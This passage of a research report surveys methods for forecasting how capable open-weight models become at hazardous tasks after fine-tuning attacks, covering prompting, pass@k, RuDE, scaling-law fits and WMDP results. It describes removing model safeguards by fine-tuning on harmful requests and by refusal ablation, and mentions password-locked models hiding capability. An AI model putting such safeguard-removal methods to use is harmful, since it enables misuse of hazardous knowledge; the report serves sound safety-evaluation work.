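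Small models may gain the most from fine-tuning relative to prompting. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) tested a Gemma model with one billion weights on a harmless spatial task. The model failed even with 400 examples in the prompt, but succeeded after fine-tuning on data from the same training set. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, the smaller of two Gemini models did worse with prompting than with plain fine-tuning on some tests, such as logical deductions. Ranking models of different sizes by their prompt scores could therefore understate how dangerous the small ones could become after fine-tuning.

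Most of this research compares two ways of adapting one model. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) offers a statistical test that picked the better of prompting and fine-tuning for GPT-2 in 61,948 of 64,000 trials (97%). There is less evidence on ranking different models, and it is less encouraging. Among the 50 variants that Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless tasks, one few-shot score was the best single predictor, but another was worse than guessing.

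### When the prompt score is too low

A post-trained model may refuse hazardous questions even when the prompt contains many answered ones. If it refuses less often as examples are added, part of the slope measures the effect of safety training on refusals instead of the model's ability. The usual way of scoring WMDP avoids much of this problem.

A short context window can also hide a model's ability by limiting how many examples fit in the prompt. With randomly chosen examples, the standard Llama-2-7B, which can read about 4,000 tokens, scored 56% on Bertsch and colleagues' banking questions, while a version adapted to read 80,000 tokens scored 88%. Long examples fill the window faster. The classification examples averaged about 25 tokens and the examples of summarised conversations about 168, so a 32,000-token window holds roughly 1,300 of the first but only 190 of the second. A transcript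 of a successful capture-the-flag attempt can be much longer still, so very few may fit.

Examples may also fail to bring out knowledge the model has. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) pre-trained a model on artificial facts, using sentences whose grammar indicated which kind of fact came next. The model stored the facts but couldn't reliably retrieve them when it had to infer the kind of fact from examples. Fine-tuning then gave it a new way to retrieve them. No number of examples in the prompt would have revealed this improvement, though the setting was deliberately simple. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) also warns that prompting doesn't reliably bring out a model's best performance.

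Fine-tuning on enough data can add a new kind of solution, which is even harder to predict from the prompt score. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) gave models examples of unfamiliar mathematical functions. The models fitted the examples with the kinds of function they had seen in pre-training, even when none of these was right.

### Separating format from knowledge

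The prompt score is too high a measure of what the model knows when the examples contain the answers. Gemini knew nothing about the fictional celebrities beforehand, so its nearly perfect score measured how well it could use the text in the prompt. A model with filtered training data could use a source text in the same way. Subtler leaks are common when evaluators choose examples that resemble each question, because similar questions often have the same answer and the model may only need to copy it. On the banking questions, choosing similar examples added 51.5 points with one example in the prompt but only 4.9 points with 1,500.

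Whether such help should count depends on the attack budget. If the attacker has the documents that supplied the examples, fine-tuning could put the same information into the weights, and testing the model with that information in the prompt gives a rough idea of what it could do with it. If the attacker lacks those documents, the evaluator should choose examples about other facts, remove near-duplicates of the test questions, and use the same randomly chosen examples for every question.

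Examples also teach the answer format, which can produce large gains without any new knowledge. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), replacing the correct answers in the examples with random ones barely lowered scores on harmless tasks. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) attributes much of the gain from examples to learning which answers are allowed and how to write them. When Bertsch and colleagues gave two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, more examples of a 151-category task, part of the early gain also came from fewer invalid category names.

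Random answers are therefore a useful control, as are meaningless labels. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) replaced labels such as "positive" with arbitrary symbols, so that a model could only score well by learning the link between inputs and symbols from the examples. This ability grew with model size and the number of examples, while the ability to recognise a familiar task did not. *Contrast Matters* (2026) suggests comparing a model's answers when given random examples with its answers when given none. Similar answers would indicate that they come from the model's weights. The paper also uses shuffled examples to measure how readily a model copies labels from the prompt.

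For a hazard test, an evaluator could run the same questions with several kinds of example. The scores below are invented.

| Examples in the prompt | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 50 harmless chemistry questions in the same format | 45 | 25 |
| 50 hazardous questions about other facts | 48 | 40 |
| 50 hazardous questions that include the tested facts | 90 | 88 |

Model X gains 25 points from harmless examples, so it probably had most of the knowledge already and struggled mainly with the format. Model Y gains little until the examples come from the hazardous subject. Those examples may be weakening its refusals or helping it draw on related knowledge. If the gain remains when the evaluator replaces the correct answers with random ones, the correct answers didn't cause it, and weaker refusals become a more likely explanation. The evaluator could then repeat the test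 on a version that doesn't refuse. The scores of 90 and 88 show only that both models can use answers given in the prompt. For an attacker without those answers, 48 and 40 are better starting points for a forecast, though both could still be well below the highest scores the models could reach after fine-tuning.

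## Repeated sampling and answer ranking as forecasts of reinforcement learning

Solved examples show a model what a good answer looks like, whether in the prompt or in the fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning usually provides no such examples, so the model has to produce good answers itself. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model writes several answers to each training problem, often eight. The update then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all the answers are wrong, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

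Rare successes therefore matter more than the average score. Suppose two models both average 10% on 100 problems. Model R always solves the same ten and never solves the other 90, while Model S solves each problem one time in ten. Reinforcement learning has no correct answers to strengthen on the 90 problems that R never solves. With S, a group of eight answers to the same problem includes at least one correct answer 57% of the time, so training can make progress on every problem. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss relied mostly on reinforcement learning, so a forecast of such an attack should distinguish models like R from models like S.

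### Measuring rare successes

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a success rate of 2% and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

Evaluators don't know p, so they sample n answers (n must be at least k), count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

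where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k answers that contain no correct one. With four correct answers out of 200, the estimate for k = 100 is 93.9%. Putting the observed 2% into the first formula gives 86.7%, but that shortcut is too low on average, because pass@k rises ever more slowly as p increases. The estimator is unbiased: if the true rate is 2%, its results average 86.7% over many batches, though any one batch can be well off. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns against drawing exactly k answers and checking for a success, which gives a much noisier result. A single large batch also provides estimates for every smaller k. For a whole test, evaluators calculate pass@k for each problem and then average.

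Pass@k doesn't work on a multiple-choice test like WMDP, because 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time. It needs questions that are hard to guess, such as capture-the-flag exercises or questions with written answers. A model that always refuses scores zero at any k, so evaluators have to suppress its refusals first.

Measuring pass@k at large k takes a lot of compute, though the method is supposed to take little. Sampling 256 answers to each of 500 questions produces 128,000 answers. A typical reinforcement learning step uses eight answers to each of 128 problems, so the same number of answers would supply 125 training steps. Sampling still takes less compute than training because it doesn't update the weights, but every answer has to be graded. Software can check whether an attempt at a capture-the-flag exercise found the flag, but grading a long answer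 about biology takes an expert or a reliable model.

### Does training add ability?

Pass@k can serve as a ceiling only if reinforcement learning adds no new solutions, and researchers disagree about whether it does. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on harmless problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly every problem the trained model could. Yue and colleagues concluded that training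 makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved, they found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports on 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for trivia recall, which is closer to a test of hazardous knowledge. Trained models recalled clearly more facts with up to 64 attempts, but their lead narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256.

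Other researchers dispute the conclusion. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would add ability, and ProRL, which trained a model for longer than usual, reported that it did. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why the usual comparison could miss such gains. Once a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that figure, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries, which may reduce its success on other problems. In the paper's run on mathematics problems, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

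Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems stopped being solvable. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model with a 0.5% success rate has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. In their other, more convincing experiment, they updated the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were initially wrong, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

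The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-weight model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints along the way. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When they first fine-tuned the checkpoints on one worked solution per problem, it still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The rise in pass@32 without fine-tuning is only weak evidence against Yue and colleagues, because they often saw the original models overtake the reinforcement-trained ones at values of k above 32.

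*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. 256 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.2%, so a solution that seems new after training may only have been rare before. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this, because an attacker benefits from the solution whether it was new or rare.

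### Pass@k as a ceiling and as a ranking

If Yue and colleagues are right, an evaluator could treat the unmodified model's pass@k at large k as an upper bound on what reinforcement learning alone can achieve. The bound would be very loose, since with all six training algorithms they tried, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. It also wouldn't apply to an attacker with worked solutions from a stronger model. They found that a model fine-tuned on such solutions beat its original version at every k they plotted.

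A small experiment with artificial tasks shows that the supposed ceiling can also be far too low. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit (going back to 0 after 9). Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both. Qu also trained some versions on 100 or 300 solved sequences before reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of 150 new problems solved.

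| Model | Solved sequences seen | Pass@1 before | Pass@64 before | Pass@1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 0.064 | 0.180 | 0.452 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 0.751 | 0.893 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.476 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 0.548 | 0.633 | 0.979 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 0.960 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
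| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 0.192 | 0.533 | 0.868 |

In every row where the model improved, pass@1 after training was higher than pass@64 before it. Gemma went from solving none of the problems to solving nearly half. Qu later found that, before training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for it to start learning. These successes were so rare that none had appeared in a test of 150 problems.

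Gains this large are probably easier to achieve on Qu's task than in mathematics, because a single procedure solves every problem and a model that learns it from a few successes can apply it to the rest. Hazardous tasks presumably fall in between. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how similar gains could occur on long tasks. If a model gets each of 20 independent steps right half the time, it finishes about one attempt in a million. If reinforcement learning on easier problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it finishes 12% of attempts. Sampling the unmodified model any realistic number of times would not have revealed this potential.

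Pass@k looks better as a way to rank models. In Qu's study, nine versions had at least one success before training, six of which are in the table. Pass@64 before training ranks 35 of their 36 pairs in the same order as pass@1 after training. Pass@1 before training ranks 34 correctly, so the extra sampling added almost nothing in this case. Bansal and colleagues also found that checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards, but they compared early and late checkpoints, which can be distinguished by most signals.

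The largest study is *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), which used over a million GPU-hours and trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion weights. Kang and colleagues gave models different amounts and kinds of supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics. In one group of Llama variants, the average score before reinforcement learning explained 43% of the variation in the final score. Forecasts from pass@k at large k, or from loss on held-out worked solutions, did considerably better, explaining up to 50 percentage points more of the variation. The study compared different ways of preparing a model, not models from competing developers.

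Forecasting which particular problems a model will learn to solve is harder. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested 18 differently trained versions of two small models on competition mathematics. Among problems the original models rarely solved, the original success rate correlated with the later gain at only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. Duan also tried other signals, such as the probability the model gave to a correct solution and a larger model's success rate. The best signal or combination of signals explained only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in gains. For final accuracy, the figures were 54% and 58%, which is encouraging because a release decision depends on the model's final accuracy rather than its gain.

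A version of the same model that someone else had already trained with reinforcement learning was a better guide. The gains of one such version correlated with those of a new run at 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.33 and 0.17 for all the other signals combined. An evaluator can test such a version without training anything, and many popular open-weight models already have one, though newly released models do not.

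### Ranking a good answer above a flawed one

A model may recognise a good answer that it would almost never write, as Gekhman and colleagues found with probes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, use this kind of recognition as a forecast. Their method, RuDE (Rubric-based Discriminative Evaluation), tests base models on pairs of answers, one good and one deliberately flawed. For a question x with a good answer y⁺ and a flawed answer y⁻, the score is

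S = the share of pairs for which ln P(y⁺ | x) > ln P(y⁻ | x).

The two answers must be about equally long, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text.

Li and colleagues built 28,683 pairs of answers to harmless questions from four tests of open-ended answering. Each question has a list of criteria, such as stating the correct depth for chest compressions. One language model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote an answer and revised it until another, GPT-4.1, judged that it met every criterion. Gemini-3-Pro then wrote a version of similar length that broke one to five chosen criteria and met the rest, which GPT-4.1 checked in the same way. Li and colleagues discarded answers that still failed after five rounds. They reviewed 100 pairs themselves and agreed with the labels 92% of the time.

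The evaluation compared the scores of 16 base models, ranging from 4 billion to a trillion weights, with those of each developer's post-trained version. It took about 100 GPU-hours in total.

| Test | Subject | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | Complex instructions | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| PRBench | Law and finance | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 0.67 | 0.66 |
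| WritingBench | Creative writing | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Li and colleagues claim a correlation above 0.9, but only one of the four tests reached it, and perplexity did just as well on that test, at 0.93. RuDE's advantage was on medical advice, where perplexity had a correlation of 0.04 and MMLU scores were also only weakly related to the post-trained results. This is promising because medical advice is the closest of the four subjects to biology, but 16 models are too few to measure the correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.67 runs from about 0.26 to 0.88.

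Model size may account for much of the correlation. Across the 16 models, the rank correlation between number of weights and average RuDE score is about 0.92. Larger models usually do better after post-training too, so an evaluator might have ranked the models nearly as well by size alone. A fairer test would compare models of about the same size.

It is also unclear how far the score measures a model's ability to recognize good answers. Li and colleagues showed each model two solved examples, then a pair of answers labelled A and B, and asked it to pick the better one. Qwen2.5-7B was right only 41% of the time on medical pairs in which the flawed answer broke five criteria, which is worse than guessing. It may often have failed to give a valid choice, in which case its score partly reflects how well it follows the format. When the flawed answer broke only one criterion, average accuracy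 was about 50%, roughly the same as guessing, on three of the four tests.

Each developer used its own data and methods for post-training. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that RuDE works regardless of how a model is post-trained. However, a developer that builds a strong base model is probably also good at post-training, which would strengthen the correlation without making RuDE any better at predicting what one attacker could do with each model.

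To address this, they trained three of the models on medical questions in a smaller experiment, using the same reinforcement learning recipe for 200 steps. Qwen2.5-14B ranked first, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B third, as RuDE had predicted. Ranking by size would have reversed the last two. This is the most relevant part of the study for forecasting an attack, but a random order of three models is right one time in six. Qwen3-4B also belongs to a newer generation than Qwen2.5-7B, so many other signals might also have ranked it higher.

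Evaluators could build similar pairs for hazardous subjects, such as a sound diagnosis of a failed laboratory procedure and a subtly wrong one. The good answers would themselves be hazardous, and a commercial model might refuse to write them. The usual way of scoring WMDP already ranks short answers by probability, so evaluators would need to show that the longer pairs predict fine-tuned results better than WMDP does. Li and colleagues describe recognising good answers as necessary but not sufficient for writing them.

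### Multi-step work with tools

Base models are hard to test as agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line) because they tend to continue the text instead of following instructions over many turns. *APTBench* (2025), by researchers at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, avoids this problem by converting agent tasks and records of successful attempts into multiple-choice or text-completion questions. A question might give the first six commands of a successful software repair and four options for the next one. The paper reports that scores on these questions predict a model's later performance as an agent better than general benchmarks do, and that the test costs much less than running a post-trained agent through whole tasks.

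The tasks are harmless, and questions like these leave out much of what makes agent work difficult. Each step comes from a record of a successful attempt, so the model always starts from a good position and never has to notice and repair its own mistakes. Asking for the next command would also reveal little about the poor time management that held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's hacking tests.

Qu's experiment shows that tests of single steps can be misleading. After learning both operations, all three models carried out each one almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any test problem that combined them. Conversely, versions that had practised one operation only within longer sequences sometimes used it correctly in complete solutions but almost always failed to perform it alone.

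Qu proposes a measurement closer to the whole task. The evaluator gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and records H(t), the chance that it completes the rest. H(0) is the chance of solving the task unaided. If H(t) is much higher than H(0) after only a few steps, the model can complete most of the task but has trouble getting started. Evaluators could try this on capture-the-flag exercises, where software can check the result and partial solutions often exist. This would show where an unmodified model gets stuck, but nobody has yet shown that either this measurement or *APTBench* predicts how well a model can hack after malicious fine-tuning.

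## Fits across many models from public benchmark scores

Most models have published scores on tests of general ability. An observational scaling law uses these to predict a score that is harder to measure. The evaluator measures that score on some existing models, fits a curve relating it to their published scores, and can then predict it for a new model from that model's published scores alone.

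The method comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Ordinary scaling laws relate performance to the computing power used in training. They work best within one series of models, because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same computing power. Ruan and colleagues instead compared models by what they could already do.

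### From a table of scores to a curve

These fits start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the columns contain much of the same information. Principal component analysis replaces them with a few summary scores. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across the models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

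When two positively correlated benchmarks are standardised, the first principal component weights each by 0.707. A model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on one test and 0.9 above on the other gets a first score of 0.707 × (1.5 + 0.9), or 1.70. Its second score is 0.707 × (1.5 − 0.9), or 0.42, which measures the gap between its two results.

Ruan and colleagues did this for 77 base models in 21 families, a family being a series such as Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and a few other skills. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

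If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's scores on these components, and Y is its score on the harder task as a fraction between 0 and 1, the curve is

ln(Y / (1 − Y)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃.

The left side is the log-odds of Y. It can take any value, so the right side can be linear while Y follows an S-shaped logistic curve between 0 and 1. Fitting the curve means choosing α and the three βs.

The equation has no term for the model's developer. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the line differed between families. Ruan and colleagues assume that families differ only in how much compute they need to reach a given capability. Two models with the same capability scores should then do equally well on the harder task, whoever trained them.

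To test this, they fitted curves to the 47 models with the least training compute and predicted the scores of the other 30. On tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, these predictions were much more accurate than predictions based on compute. In September 2024, they checked the curves they had published that May against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that the predictions held up well.

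Curves fitted to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's score on two collections of agent tasks, and programming ability was among the most important inputs. But this was a small test, because the researchers held out only the top tenth of models on each collection, and GPT-4 was the one they named for both.

Ruan and colleagues' work on prompting methods is more relevant to forecasting the effects of fine-tuning. They fitted one curve to scores on school mathematics problems with ordinary prompts, another to scores when the model wrote out its reasoning first, and a third to scores when the final answer was a majority vote over five such responses. All three curves predicted the stronger models' scores fairly well. An evaluator could likewise fit a separate curve to scores after a fine-tuning attack. Ruan and colleagues did not try this, and they list fine-tuning as future work.

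### Using scores after an attack

Here, Y is the score after a standard fine-tuning attack. Public leaderboards don't contain that number, so the evaluator has to attack some models to get it. Every model should get the same data, computing power and search over settings. Otherwise, differences between the attacks will look like differences between the models. The curve applies only to that attack budget. Predicting the effect of more attack data needs a different scaling law.

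A dozen models may be enough, since Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models reproduced the main trends they had found for prompting methods with 47. Their selection rule uses only the capability scores, so an evaluator could choose the models before attacking any of them. With so few results, using only the first component would be sensible, because a curve with three components has four numbers to fit.

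Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacked models score 30% at capability 0 and 50% at capability 1. The odds of a correct answer are 3/7 and 1, so each unit of capability multiplies the odds by 7/3. At capability 2 the odds are 7/3, which gives a forecast of 70%. In log-odds, the three scores are −0.85, 0 and 0.85.

An error of 0.6 on the log-odds scale widens the forecast to a range of about 56% to 81%. If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6, roughly a third of models will fall outside that range, and the 95% range is 42% to 88%. Such a forecast could help in choosing which models to test, but it couldn't show that a model would stay below a 75% threshold.

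Small errors in the attack results also change the forecast. If the true scores at capabilities 0 and 1 were 28% and 52%, the forecast at capability 2 would be 75%. If they were 32% and 48%, it would be 64%.

So does the shape of the curve. Guessing gives 25% on WMDP, so a better formula for that test is

Y = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−(α + βS))).

This curve can also pass through 30% and 50% exactly, but it gives 83% at capability 2. Two attacked models are too few to show which curve is right. Even a curve with the correct floor may fit some tasks badly, because performance can level off or get worse as models grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 3.56 percentage points for logistic curves on 66 harmless tasks, and 1.99 points for a neural network that learned the curve shapes from data. That network used each model's earlier scores and its loss on individual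 tokens, so it needs more data than a public leaderboard provides.

### Fitting the best result instead of one result

A standard attack gives one result for each model, whereas the fine-tuned ceiling is the best result within the budget. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated a similar ceiling for harmless tasks. They collected scores from thousands of models post-trained by many different people, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile at each level of pre-training compute. The fit weights a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best results.

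For models pre-trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the estimated limits were 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on hard mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether curves from one period held for models released in the next. The curves were fairly stable on four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. In mathematics, the limit for a given amount of compute kept rising, so an old curve would have underestimated what newer training methods could achieve.

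The curves are less precise as safety limits than they may seem. The share of later models that scored below the curve differed from the 98% target by 2.2 percentage points on average. Because the share can't exceed 100%, it can be at most two points too high, so in some cases at least 4.2% of models must have scored above the curve instead of the intended 2%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that base models were already close to the limit on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro, but well below it on mathematics and instruction following. By analogy, fine-tuning might raise WMDP scores only a little and scores on long problems much more. A version of this analysis for hazardous tasks would be expensive, because an evaluator would expect only one result in 50 to exceed the 98th percentile, and few people publish the results of their attacks.

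### General ability and hazardous knowledge

A curve based on general benchmarks can predict hazardous ability only if hazardous ability rises with general ability. For hazardous knowledge, the correlation is close. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for 26 chat models from the first principal component of their scores on 12 benchmarks. Its rank correlation with WMDP accuracy was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (They print these as negative because their safety score falls as WMDP accuracy rises.) Training compute predicted WMDP accuracy about as well.

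If both scores are normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.875 means that about 85% of model pairs are ranked in the right order. Many of those pairs are easy to rank because the models ranged from half a billion weights to well over a hundred billion. Nobody attacked the models for this study, so it shows only which ones had the most hazardous knowledge before fine-tuning.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, provide the nearest data on hazardous tasks after an attack. They removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 405 billion weights by fine-tuning them on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they measured accuracy on WMDP, scored in the usual way, and the share of openly dangerous questions that the model agreed to answer. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of usable hazardous knowledge.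 The table shows the biology results in percent, with the combined scores calculated from the published figures.

| Model | WMDP accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Combined score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57 → 57 | 2 → 58 | 1 → 33 |
| Llama 3B | 66 → 67 | 3 → 70 | 2 → 47 |
| Llama 8B | 73 → 73 | 0 → 73 | 0 → 53 |
| Llama 70B (version 3.3) | 82 → 82 | 18 → 78 | 15 → 64 |
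| Llama 405B | 85 → 85 | 3 → 80 | 3 → 68 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 51 → 45 | 74 → 51 | 38 → 23 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67 → 67 | 75 → 79 | 50 → 53 |
| Qwen 7B | 75 → 75 | 43 → 98 | 32 → 74 |
| Qwen 32B | 81 → 82 | 20 → 95 | 16 → 78 |
| Qwen 72B | 84 → 84 | 21 → 92 | 18 → 77 |

The gap between the combined scores before and after the attack mostly widened with size. For Llama, it grew from 32 points at 1B to 65 at 405B, though it was slightly smaller at 70B than at 8B because the released 70B model already answered 18% of the dangerous questions. For Qwen, it grew from 3 points at 1.5B to about 60 at 32B and 72B. The smallest Qwen model already refused little, and fine-tuning made it perform worse, so an attacker would have no reason to fine-tune it.

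With safeguards intact, the combined score ranks these models barely better than chance, ordering 25 of the 45 pairs (56%) correctly. WMDP accuracy before the attack orders 39 pairs (87%) correctly, partly because it is one of the two factors in the combined score and the attack barely changed it. A curve fitted across models would have added almost nothing to the WMDP scores.

In five of the six pairs that WMDP accuracy misorders, a Qwen model finished above a Llama model that had a higher WMDP score. The attack is at least partly responsible, since fine-tuning raised Llama 70B's compliance to only 78%, while refusal ablation, which edits the weights without any training, raised it to 99%. A curve fitted to the results of a weak attack will partly reflect how well that attack suits each model family. The combined score also ignores damage to the model. After fine-tuning, the quality of Llama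 1B's answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 80% to 58%, while Llama 405B's fell only from 97% to 92%.

Removing refusals is a much weaker attack than training for capability. The 51 examples covered subjects such as market manipulation and were not meant to teach the models biology, so the nearly constant WMDP scores don't show how much capability specialist training could add. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two measures may overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP.

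### Forecasts for agents

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to predict scores on six harmless benchmarks. Curves were fitted to the older models in a set of 38 and tested on the newer ones. Predictions from the first principal component of scores on the other benchmarks had a root-mean-square error of 6.8 points. Predictions from Elo ratings, which are based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, had an error of 8.0 points. The error was 10.2 points for training compute and 14.6 for release date.

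An error of 6.8 points requires a safety margin of about 11 points, under the same assumptions that gave a margin of 8.2 points for an error of 5. Forecasts of scores after fine-tuning would probably have larger errors, because the attack also adds noise.

Pimpale and colleagues then predicted how well the best agents would do in January 2026. They had to forecast Elo ratings from release dates, and then benchmark scores from those ratings, because the models didn't exist yet.

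| Benchmark | Task | Simple agent setup | Best public setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Capture-the-flag exercises | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research, where 1 is the expert baseline | 0.73 | No forecast |

No one seems to have published a check of these forecasts against later results, so tests on past data are still the best evidence of their accuracy, and some of those tests looked only two months ahead. The curves also came mostly from models that improved through larger pre-training runs. Pimpale and colleagues warned that progress could be faster if newer models made better use of long reasoning.

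The difference between the two columns of forecasts also matters for predicting the result of an attack. With the same weights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems using the researchers' simple setup and 62% using the best public one. An evaluator who fits a curve to attacks with basic tools could therefore greatly underestimate an attacker with better tools, even if the curve fits perfectly.

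### Related models are not independent data

Models in the same family share training data, design and methods, so their errors are likely to be similar. Suppose 77 models belong to 21 families of equal size, and errors within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The 77 models then provide about as much information for estimating an average as 33 independent models. The problem is worse on leaderboards, which contain many slightly modified copies of the same model. In an earlier study of one leaderboard, researchers reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove such duplicates.

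Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, give each model family its own hidden ability level, added to the effects of size and training data. They prove that the estimates become reliable as the number of families grows, even if the number of models in each family stays fixed. They also say that Ruan and colleagues' approach predicts poorly because it fits separate coefficients to each family. That criticism seems more relevant to forecasts from compute, because the curve from capability scores to the harder task has no family coefficients.

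An attack curve could include a similar family effect. In the worked example, the error of 0.6 might combine differences between families, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and differences between models in the same family, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Attacking one smaller model from the new model's family could reduce the error to about 0.43 and narrow the range from 56–81% to roughly 60–78%. A fair check of the curve leaves out whole families, as with probes.

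### What the capability score measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined the construct validity of capability scores using 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. The first principal component always explained at least 73% of the variation and tended to rise with the number of weights. Kearns argues that it is largely a stand-in for model size. Another objection is that principal component analysis doesn't account for measurement error, so quirks in one benchmark's format can affect the capability score.

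Kearns proposed a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several abilities, which in turn determine its benchmark scores with some error. He compared this method with principal components and with size alone. He held out one task at a time, fitted each method to the lower-scoring 80% of language models on that task, and predicted the scores of the rest. The mean squared error on the transformed log-odds scale was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone.

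The improvement over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The much larger error for size alone suggests that the first component is more than a stand-in for size. In one typical fit, size explained only about half of the component's variation. For a forecast, it doesn't matter much whether the component is a pure measure of ability, as long as it predicts the result of the attack better than size does.

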